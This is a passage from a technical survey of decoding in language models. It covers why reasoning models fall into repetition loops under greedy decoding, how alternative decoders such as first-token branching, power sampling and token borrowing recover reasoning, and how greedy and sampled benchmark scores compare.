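To test this in practice, the team trained two kinds of small recurrent network on Wikipedia sentences. Under greedy decoding, 12.35% of texts from one kind and 1.53% from the other passed 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of any training example. No text passed that length under sampling without truncation. For a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, 37.91% of greedy texts reached a limit of 500 tokens. A redesign in which the end token's probability can only rise reduced that share to zero, but made the model worse at predicting real text.

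### Nine reasoning models on competition problems

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. They drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as a loop if the same run of 30 words or tokens (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times. The 20 answers can differ even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy. In one check, five greedy continuations of the same chain produced two different versions.

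The table gives the share of greedy answers that looped, under the standard definition and a stricter one.

| Model | At least 20 repeats | At least 60 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
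| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

All the models looped less at higher temperatures, and within each family the larger models looped less than the smaller ones. Under a much broader definition of looping, ten repeats of a 10-gram, QwQ-32B's looping rate would be 49%. Pipis and colleagues read the additional cases and found nearly all of them harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed many times.

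Harder problems caused more loops, except in the two Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy problems. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the looping rate was 51% on the 20 hardest problems and 13% on the 20 easiest, with difficulty measured by accuracy at temperature 0.8. The Phi-4 models often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated that they would now give the answer in plain text. They reached that point more often on easy problems. This resembles the failure that Welleck and colleagues analysed in 2020, in which the end token never becomes the most likely one.

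OpenThinker3, which loops in 30% of answers, learned by imitating chains of thought from QwQ-32B, which loops in 4%. Pipis and colleagues argue that a perfect student would loop as rarely as its teacher, so errors in learning must be a main cause of loops. Model size alone cannot explain the differences, since the 32B distilled Qwen is as large as QwQ-32B but loops in 37% of answers. But the loop rate does not measure how large the learning errors are. As in the parity task, a tiny change in probabilities can change the greedy answer completely, so a student could match its teacher closely and still loop far more often.

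*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), however, reports no significant relation between looping and either model size or distillation. Its benchmark, LoopBench, contains 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The three distilled Qwen models looped less as size increased, from 62% at 7B to 50% at 32B, but the Qwen3 models stayed between 27% and 31% from 8B to 32B. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later DeepSeek model looped in 15% of its answers, half the rate of the ordinary Qwen3-8B. These figures come from sampling at temperature 0.6 with a penalty on repeated tokens, so they don't directly contradict the greedy results. But they suggest that a model trained by imitation need not loop if the data and the student model are good enough.

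Duan and colleagues also distinguish loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Digit loops were about as common in ordinary models as in reasoning models. Statement loops occurred in at most 3% of answers from ordinary models, but in 36% to 45% of those from the distilled Qwen models. Pipis and colleagues likewise found that the ordinary versions of Phi-4 and of some Qwen models barely looped on the AIME. They attribute the difference to chains of thought, which often return to earlier points, for example by restating the problem or starting again, and so give a student model something to repeat.

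### A hard step beside an easy one

Suppose a model, partway through a chain of thought, could either take the next step of a proof or restate a known fact. The right next step differs from problem to problem and may be hard to learn, while restating a fact is easy. Proposition 3.1 in the paper by Pipis and colleagues describes what imitation does in this case.

Take n types of context, all equally common. In contexts of type i, the training data contain a hard action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy action a₀, the same one everywhere, with probability p. A learner that cannot tell the types apart has to use the same probabilities q₀, q₁ … qₙ in all of them. Its average loss is

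−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) (log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

This is lowest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm, so q₀ = p and the n hard actions split the remaining 1 − p equally, getting (1 − p)/n each. Greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, this happens when n is 3 or more.

| Indistinguishable steps forward, n | Probability of each | Probability of the easy action | Greedy choice |
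|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Forward |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Forward, right half the time |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Easy action |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Easy action |

If the easy action leads back to an earlier point, the chain returns to the same choice and greedy decoding makes it again.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a navigation task called the star graph. A start point leads to a junction, which splits into five separate paths, each with its own end. The input lists all the links in scrambled order and names the start and the goal, which is one of the ends. The training texts are walks that move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

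Beyond the junction, every point on a path has only one link forward, so a model can copy the next point from the list. At the junction, the model has to trace a path to its end to find out which of the five links leads to the goal. Transformers trained by imitation fail to learn this for paths of the length used here, even when they are large enough to represent the solution. They spread the 0.7 over the five links, so each gets about 0.14.

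A model with these probabilities and no memory of its earlier moves would loop forever under greedy decoding. At the start, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to moving to the junction, so it goes there. At the junction, it assigns 0.3 to jumping back to the start and 0.14 to each link forward, so it jumps back. A perfect learner would assign 0.7 to the right link and go straight to the goal.

A real transformer can take its earlier moves into account, so the team trained one with 85 million parameters. Its greedy accuracy was 5.48%, well below the 20% that it would get by picking a path at random. Many walks went back and forth between start and junction until they ran out of tokens. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained their graph models after learning of an error in the handling of padding, the filler tokens that make training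 sequences equally long.)

Sampling shortened the walks but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never enter a wrong path, so after each jump back they take the same path as before. The model learned to do this too, so it never corrected a wrong first choice.

In a second version, the training walks also explored. At the junction, they took the right link with probability 0.5, took one of the four wrong links with probability 0.2 in total, and jumped back with probability 0.3. A walk that reached a wrong end returned to the start. Greedy accuracy was near zero, but at temperature 1 the model reached the goal in 72% of cases, because it could now try another path after a failure. A perfect learner almost always reached the goal within the same token limit.

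The average walk at temperature 1 had 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The split at the junction is enough to explain the difference. Without a token limit, a model that has no memory, gives each of the five links a probability of 0.14, and does everything else correctly would need about 87 steps on average.

Shorter paths make the junction easier to learn and eliminate the loops. With two fewer points per path, the same transformer solved the task almost perfectly at every temperature. Shrinking the model brought the loops back. On a slightly harder form of the short task, a 12-layer model never jumped back from the junction under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. The small models also assigned the jump back a probability above its true value of 0.3, which the proposition does not predict. So lack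 of capacity can cause loops in more than one way, which fits the trend within families of real models.

OpenThinker3-1.5B produced a similar pattern on an AIME problem about grouping twelve letters into two-letter words. It counted the possible groupings correctly, then wrote over and over that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and had the student and the teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. Only the student looped, and it did so every time. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a useful new idea. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 1 of the student's.

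### The same mistake again and again

Loops can also occur when every step is easy to learn. In another version of the graph task, each training walk follows a randomly chosen path, one of five, to its end. If the path is wrong, the walk returns to the start and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. There are no random jumps back, and the model only has to learn that each path has a probability of 0.2.

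The trained model approximated these values with errors of perhaps 0.05. The same option ranked first on consecutive visits in 80% of cases, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same wrong paths and reached the goal in only 44.43% of tests. If the errors had been independent from one visit to the next, a different option would often have ranked first, and greedy decoding would soon have found the right one. At positive temperatures, accuracy was about 99%.

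A model's bias towards the same path does not come only from copying its earlier choices. Pipis and colleagues looked at the second most likely option, which greedy decoding never picks, and found that it stayed the same on consecutive visits in 60% of cases.

They class this as a second kind of learning error, but I think that puts too much of the blame on learning.

A model that learned the training walks perfectly would do worse under greedy decoding. It would give each of the five paths a probability of exactly 0.2, and software that breaks ties by a fixed rule would pick the same path on every visit, for an accuracy of 20%. The training walks choose paths at random, without favoring untried ones, so the model would not learn to avoid a path that has already failed.

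A small change to the training walks creates that preference. When a new walk returns to the junction, the probability of each path already tried drops by 0.1, and the amount removed is divided among the untried paths. After one failure, the tried path has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others has 0.225. Errors of 0.05 in either direction can no longer reverse this order, so greedy decoding chooses an untried path. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the model never entered the same path twice. Pipis and colleagues suggest preparing teacher chains in the same way, so that each return to an earlier decision leads to a new attempt, but they have not tested this on real reasoning models.

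The two mechanisms can combine. In a version of the experiment with ten paths, the training walks took the right path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. A model that cannot tell the paths apart at first can still recognise one that it has just tried and found wrong. The best estimate for that path is its true probability, 0.125, while the other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding then takes the wrong path again because it is the most probable single choice. Greedy accuracy was 15.0%, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1.

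This may best fit another of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops. Asked to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the model repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, all five of its greedy continuations corrected the error.

### Why a loop gets harder to leave

In both examples, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Duan and colleagues observed the same change in two other models, where entropy dropped almost to zero as the repetition started.

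A few repetitive training texts are enough to make a model repeat itself. In the task with the hard junction, Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training walks with ones that only move between start and junction. With the original data, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 when the walks included exploration. With the altered data, it climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. In the version without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps back from the junction rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

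The model's growing confidence is a reasonable inference from such data. A trip from start to junction and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in an ordinary walk and 1 in a looping walk. Each trip therefore multiplies the odds that the text is a looping walk by about 4.8. Those odds start at 1 to 999 and exceed 1 to 1 after five trips, so a perfect learner would also become convinced that the loop will continue.

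*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when a model can no longer escape a repetition loop under different decoding rules. Under greedy decoding, a token in the loop is locked in as soon as it is more probable than every alternative, so 40% is enough if the next best token has 35%. Under top-p sampling at temperature 1, the token is locked in once its probability reaches p, because truncation then removes every other token, whereas sampling without truncation always leaves some chance of escape.

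Lowering the temperature before truncation makes locking easier. By Chen and Wang's formula, a token with a probability of at least about 85% is certain to be locked at the common setting of temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of eleven models. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of these texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions.

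Without truncation, the chance of leaving a loop depends on how confident the model has become. If a loop has 30 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the model completes a repetition 74% of the time, and the loop lasts about three more rounds on average. At 0.9999 per token, it lasts more than 300 more rounds on average. Randomness is therefore best at breaking loops early, before the text contains many repetitions.

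Text that already contains repetition can make even a model that rarely loops by itself keep repeating. In the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B got past its first mistake and then fell into a second loop. When QwQ-32B continued the text from there with greedy decoding, it repeated the same line in all five attempts. At temperature 0.7, QwQ-32B made progress in 34 of 50 continuations, compared with 10 of 50 for OpenThinker3-1.5B.

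### What a higher temperature repairs

Changing the temperature does not alter the model's weights, so it cannot correct errors the model has learned. The effect of the remaining errors depends on their size, as the results on the two graph tasks at temperature 1 show.

| Graph task | Trained model's steps | Perfect learner's steps | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard junction, with exploration | 67.4 | 24.6 | 72% |
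| Random choice of path | 29.6 | 29.9 | About 99% |

Sampling removes nearly all of the problem in the second task, but in the first the model still has to guess at the junction, so its walks are longer and it fails more often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a reasonable fix for small errors and a stopgap for large ones.

They see signs of large errors in real models too. At high temperatures, where loops had mostly disappeared, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B. This is weaker evidence than the graph result. A smaller model may need more attempts and checking for many reasons, so longer answers do not show that the errors behind the greedy loops persist.

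Some circular reasoning also remains under sampling. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) finds that a substantial share of failed chains of thought on AIME 2025 return to steps they had already rejected, under both top-p sampling and greedy decoding. A test for repeated wording can miss such chains. Duan and colleagues found that statement loops usually begin with sentences that cover the same ground in different words. In greedy runs, a detector based on the model's internal states caught 64% to 76% of loops before the literal repetition started, typically about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens earlier, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. The early signs fit the idea that many loops start where the model cannot find a way forward.

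In the graph tasks, each action is a single token, so the jump back competes directly with each link forward, whereas an action in a chain of thought is a passage of many tokens. Pipis and colleagues argue that their proposition applies to whole passages, since the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities. But greedy decoding compares only the next tokens. Suppose five possible proof steps all begin with "Consider" and have a combined probability of 0.7, while a restatement beginning with "Wait" has 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "Consider" and then continues with one of the five steps, which may be wrong but doesn't create a loop. The first mechanism can therefore cause loops only if the possible steps differ at the token where the restatement competes with them, and nobody has measured how often they do.

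The direct evidence from real chains is also thin, consisting mainly of two answers by one 1.5B model, with another model judging what counts as progress. These cases show that the student gave useful steps much less probability than its teacher did, which the first mechanism requires. They do not show that the missing probability was spread over many similar steps. The loops that the Phi-4 models fall into after finishing a solution seem to need a different explanation.

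### Training against loops

Welleck and colleagues suggested in 2020 that training with a decoding algorithm might prevent endless text. Reinforcement learning uses a decoding algorithm, but it did not seem to help in the case of Phi-4-reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model after a light round of reinforcement learning, has a loop rate of 45%, compared with 43% for the original. A likely reason is that sampled rollouts seldom contain the loops of greedy decoding. However, this is only one pair of models, and QwQ-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning, loops very little.

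The choice of reward can affect how often sampled answers loop. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 26.5% of answers on AIME 2025 looped when each step had its own reward, compared with 48.1% for a similar method without separate step rewards. The paper counts an answer as looping if it has more than 20 self-correcting phrases, which is a far broader definition than the one Pipis and colleagues use. Its tests did not include greedy decoding.

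Developers can also collect a model's looping outputs and train against them. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short stage that does this between imitation and reinforcement learning. The developers built preference pairs from each model's own loops, so that it trained on failures that ordinary rollouts may miss. They applied the same procedure to all six models, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

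## What a different decoder recovers without further training

When greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, the model may be unable to solve the problem, or the decoder may have missed a correct chain of thought that the model could have written. Researchers can test which is true by changing the rule that picks tokens while keeping the weights fixed.

### Branching at the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave Google's PaLM-2 models only questions, without asking them to show any working. With greedy decoding, the models usually answered straight away. Wang and Zhou then started a response from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued it greedily.

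One problem is to find the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs 60% of that. Greedy decoding gave $60. The branch from the tenth most probable token began "We can calculate" and reached the correct answer, $64.

With ten chains per question, the decoder must also choose one. Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. This gap was 0.994 for the correct branch about the glasses and 0.029 for the greedy chain. They compared three ways of choosing among ten chains on the first 100 GSM8K questions.

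| Choice of chain, PaLM-2 Large | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy chain | 44% |
| Most probable of ten chains | 37% |
| Most probable of ten, adjusted for length | 51% |
| Most confident answer of ten | 72% |

The most probable chain did worse than the greedy one, probably because bare answers are short and short texts tend to have higher probabilities.

On GSM8K as a whole, the method raised PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of the instruction-tuned version. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, because most samples also began with a direct answer. Greedy decoding mainly hid the model's tendency to write out the steps, which a prompt can also elicit. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models that already reason at length.

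In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried the method on newer models, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 36.3%. They also found that the most probable first tokens often lead to near-copies of the same wrong solution. Their version starts from the first tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and branches again where the model's confidence drops. It reached 41.7% with Llama but did worse than the original method with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The original method has to locate the answer in the text, so it suits numerical problems better than open questions.

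### One opening for every problem

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for a single opening that works on all problems. They studied base models, which have had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. They collected 20 probable two-token openings, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most with one another. The search did not require knowing the correct answers.

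For Olmo 3 7B, the best opening tested was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Starting every answer with it raised sampled accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Answers also grew from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but the opening still improved accuracy when both sets of answers were cut to the same length, at any limit from 1,000 tokens up.

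The full stop ranked second among the model's possible first tokens, so greedy decoding would usually not choose it. In a separate training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%. At 65%, greedy decoding chooses it, so greedy accuracy could jump as it does at the threshold in the parity task.

The opening contains no mathematics. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's later training data. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, responses that opened with "Chicken" scored 37.2%, up from 2.4%. The model had evidently learned to associate the first word with the kind of text that follows it.

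### Sharpening whole chains

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed the probabilities of entire chains. Their target, the power distribution, gives a chain x the probability

p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where p is the model's own probability, the sum covers all possible chains, and α is above 1. Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to each next-token distribution separately and rescales at every step. The two methods can push in opposite directions, as the earlier example of two-token chains shows.

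| Chain | Model's probability | Power distribution, α = 4 | Temperature 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| ba | 30% | 19% | 42% |
| bb | 30% | 19% | 42% |

Low temperature favours b as the first token because the chains that start with b have more probability in total. The power distribution favours a because the most probable chain starts with a. As α grows, the power distribution concentrates on that chain, while low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding.

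Karan and Du argue that the power distribution suits reasoning because it avoids tokens that look good at first but lead only to improbable continuations. But if ba and bb both lead to the correct answer, the power distribution lowers that answer's probability from 60% to 39%, while low temperature raises it to 84%.

Nobody can compute the sum over all chains, so Karan and Du use a standard sampling technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios between probabilities:

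1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Replace the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)^α q(x | x′) / (p(x)^α q(x′ | x))), where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then start the next block.

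Suppose the sampler is as likely to propose the rewrite from the current text as the current text from the rewrite. At α = 4, it always accepts a more probable rewrite, and it accepts one that is half as probable one time in 16. With enough repetitions, the results follow the power distribution.

Karan and Du compared the sampler with training on the MATH problems using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks.

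| Model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
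| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics and did better on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. Lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of power sampling's gain over the base model, with 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The large lead over GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini is mostly due to a poor training run, which barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. With several attempts per problem on MATH-500, power sampling kept the base model's variety, while GRPO lost some of it.

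The sampler generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for an average answer of 679 tokens. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so at the same block size a 6,000-token answer would require about 78 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. Faster versions followed. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 settings and ran 7 to 40 times faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on the few places where entropy is high, because the power distribution differs from the base model mainly there.

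### Does the gain come from selection?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that these samplers never get close to the power distribution and simply search for probable text. *Power-SMC*, for example, extends many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the more promising ones. In one run with 64 partial answers, the final set came from only six distinct beginnings.

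*Power-SMC* also tests a cruder search that does not try to follow the power distribution. It extends 16 answers at temperature 1/4 and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most probable. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this search, compared with 70.6% with the paper's own method and 63.1% with temperature 1/4 alone. Most of the gain over temperature 1/4 alone on this benchmark therefore seems to come from choosing among candidates.

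To check whether the power distribution is a good target, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it closely. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B then gave answers that were far too short, because every extra token lowers a chain's probability. The instruction-tuned version improved from 75.4% at temperature 1/4 to 78.4%, but Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6%, below the 46.6% it reached with *Power-SMC*. The samplers don't reach this target, which may keep them from producing very short answers.

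Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested sharpening in a majority vote. They drew eight answers per problem and either gave each answer one vote or weighted its vote by p³, which corresponds to α = 4. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine settings. In the worst case, Nemotron-4B on a set of olympiad problems, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single sample.

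This can happen when the correct answer is spread over several chains and a wrong one is concentrated in a single probable chain, as in the two-token example. The effect's strength also varies widely between problems. If one chain is e times as probable as another, its vote counts about 20 times as much. If it is e¹⁰ times as probable, as can easily happen with long texts, its vote outweighs all the others. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore sets α separately for each question.

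### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Power sampling helps less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the AIME with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for greedy decoding. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding (13.3%). Power sampling also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

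The main experiment combines the base model with a version of it trained by GRPO. Both models receive the same text at every step. If their most probable next tokens match, the decoder samples from the base model at temperature 0.6. If the tokens differ, which happens at only about 4% of positions, the decoder takes the trained model's most probable token.

The table gives results on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

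| Decoder | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Qwen3-4B | 10.26% | 31.02% | 61.64% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 19.77% | 39.41% | 61.40% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.98% | 41.69% | 67.50% |

With a single attempt, the combination came close to the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved about seven more problems than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0 points). Its lead over the base model is less certain because the interval includes zero. Randomly choosing one of the two models for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.45% at 256 attempts, so the advantage depends on combining the models within an answer. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with 72.50% for the combination and 66.82% for the trained model.

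At a share of 4%, an average answer of 6,217 tokens contains about 250 borrowed ones. Each changes the text that the base model continues from, and answers became almost twice as long as the base model's own. Most of the borrowed tokens may not matter individually. In the successful answers to problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

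Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler changes:

- Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%.
- Adding the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models disagreed raised it to 14.7%.
- Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, lowered it to 4.5%.

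The base model's uncertainty predicts quite well where its probabilities differ most from the trained model's. Knowing where to intervene is not enough, though, because using the base model's most probable token at those positions helps much less than using the trained model's.

The experiment shows that the base model can generate most of a good solution if the model trained with reinforcement learning supplies a few of the tokens. Whether the base model could reliably choose those tokens by itself remains untested.

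The base model's results are more direct evidence about greedy failures. The model solved 14 of the 120 problems with one greedy attempt at each, and about 74 at least once with 256 samples each. Some of the 74 may be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

### Greedy runs from altered internal states

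Sampling can also miss problems that a greedy run solves. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared six samples at temperature 0.7 with six greedy runs on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They left one greedy run unchanged. To make the others differ, they overwrote the network's internal vector for the last token of the prompt at layer 26 with zeros, random numbers, a shuffled copy of itself, or the vector for the first token. The rest of the network then ran as usual.

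The table adds up the results for all four models, with 1,000 problems per model on each benchmark. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

| Benchmark | Unsolved by six samples | Of these, solved by ordinary greedy decoding | Of these, solved by at least one of six greedy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 246 | 6 | 48 |
| MATH | 1,306 | 46 | 175 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,233 | 74 | 342 |

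One of these problems asks how many ways ten coloured plates can be arranged around a table without the two green ones being next to each other. All six samples from Qwen2.5-3B were wrong, while ordinary greedy decoding gave the correct answer, 588.

Problems like this matter because developers often discard a training problem as too hard when no sampled answer is correct. But ordinary greedy decoding solved only about 3% of the mathematics problems that sampling had left unsolved. The larger figure of about 14% depends on altering the model's internal states, and Zhou and colleagues stress that this changes the model's computation and is not a way of decoding. The MMLU-Pro results are harder to interpret because six random guesses among ten options would include the right one 47% of the time.

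Zhou and colleagues also do not report how many problems the samples solved and the greedy runs missed. Moreover, any second batch of attempts would solve some of the problems the first batch missed. If each sample has a 5% chance of solving a problem, six samples will all fail 74% of the time, and six more would then have a 26% chance of solving it.

A further test addresses this by replacing one sample with one altered greedy run, with the total number of runs unchanged. This solved about 1.7 more problems per 1,000 on average. It helped in all four MMLU-Pro settings but in only four of the eight mathematics settings. For mathematics, an altered greedy run therefore seems about as useful as one more sample.

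### Which comparisons match compute

Extra attempts or extra computation could explain many of these gains, and the studies control for them to different degrees.

| Method | Compared with | Attempts | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token branching, ten chains | Majority vote over ten samples | Equal | Not matched, since worked solutions are longer than direct answers |
| Fixed opening | Same model without it | Equal | Matched when answers have the same length limit |
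| Original power sampler | One ordinary answer | One final answer each | About 8.8 times as many tokens |
| Votes weighted by p³ | Equal votes | Same eight answers | Matched |
| Borrowed tokens | Trained model alone | Equal | Two models run at every token |
| Six greedy runs, five of them altered | Six samples | Equal | Same number of runs |

The fixed opening is the strongest evidence that a small change in decoding can recover a skipped ability, because it gives one answer per problem and selects nothing at test time. First-token branching differs from the majority vote in both how it produces chains and how it chooses among them. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, changing only the choice among ten chains can move accuracy from 37% to 72%. It would be fairer to compare power sampling with a vote or another selection rule applied to about nine ordinary answers than with a single answer.

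A developer choosing a decoder needs to compare accuracy at equal inference compute. Compute doesn't need to be matched when testing whether the weights can produce a solution at all, because one valid chain is enough, however many attempts it took. The chain itself needs checking, since a correct final answer may be a lucky guess.

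## Greedy and sampled scores of released models

Most people run released models with greedy or sampled decoding, without search or selection. Several research groups have tested the same weights both ways. Greedy decoding usually gave higher scores for the models of 2023 and 2024, but some models that reason at length score much lower with it.

### Models with short chains

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K and HumanEval, at temperature 1 without truncation. All seven models scored higher with greedy decoding, by 0.7 to 11.5 points on GSM8K and 5.5 to 26.7 points on HumanEval. The gap is probably larger for code because one wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a model can often correct a slip in prose.

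Sampling lowered scores less in open-ended writing. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, Llama-3-8B scored 24.1 for coding with greedy decoding and 16.0 with sampling, but about 42 for creative tasks with either method. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, sampling did better for six of the seven models, though never by more than 2.4 points. Song and colleagues suggest that this benchmark's questions are simpler and more open.

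They found no relation between a model's size and how much its sampled scores vary. On GSM8K, however, larger Qwen2 models kept more of their greedy accuracy, on average, under sampling: 45% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 58% for the 1.5-billion model and 86% for the 7-billion model. The three Yi models, from 6 to 34 billion parameters, all kept at least 95%, so size can't be the only factor.

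Models sampled at high temperatures often fail to finish their answers. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open models on 50 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the others lost at most 10. The six models lost points because more of their responses hit the 1,024-token limit or ended without an answer, not because wrong answers became more common. When Llama 3.1 8B did finish an answer at 1.3, its accuracy was within a point of its greedy accuracy on the same questions.

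Hermes-3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model but differ in their later training. Sampling lowered Hermes's score by 19 points and Llama's by 38, so how much a model loses under sampling depends a lot on its later training.

Sampling at a lower temperature reduces scores less. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) fine-tuned several models on verified solutions and tested them at temperature 0.8. Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling by 0.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K, but by 4.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

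Sampling lowers accuracy most on problems with many dependent steps, as the earlier calculation for a 500-step chain predicts. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether models can write out tree-structured expressions and then recover them. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1. Its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% on expressions nested five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature on those nested two levels deep.

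### Models that lose accuracy with greedy decoding

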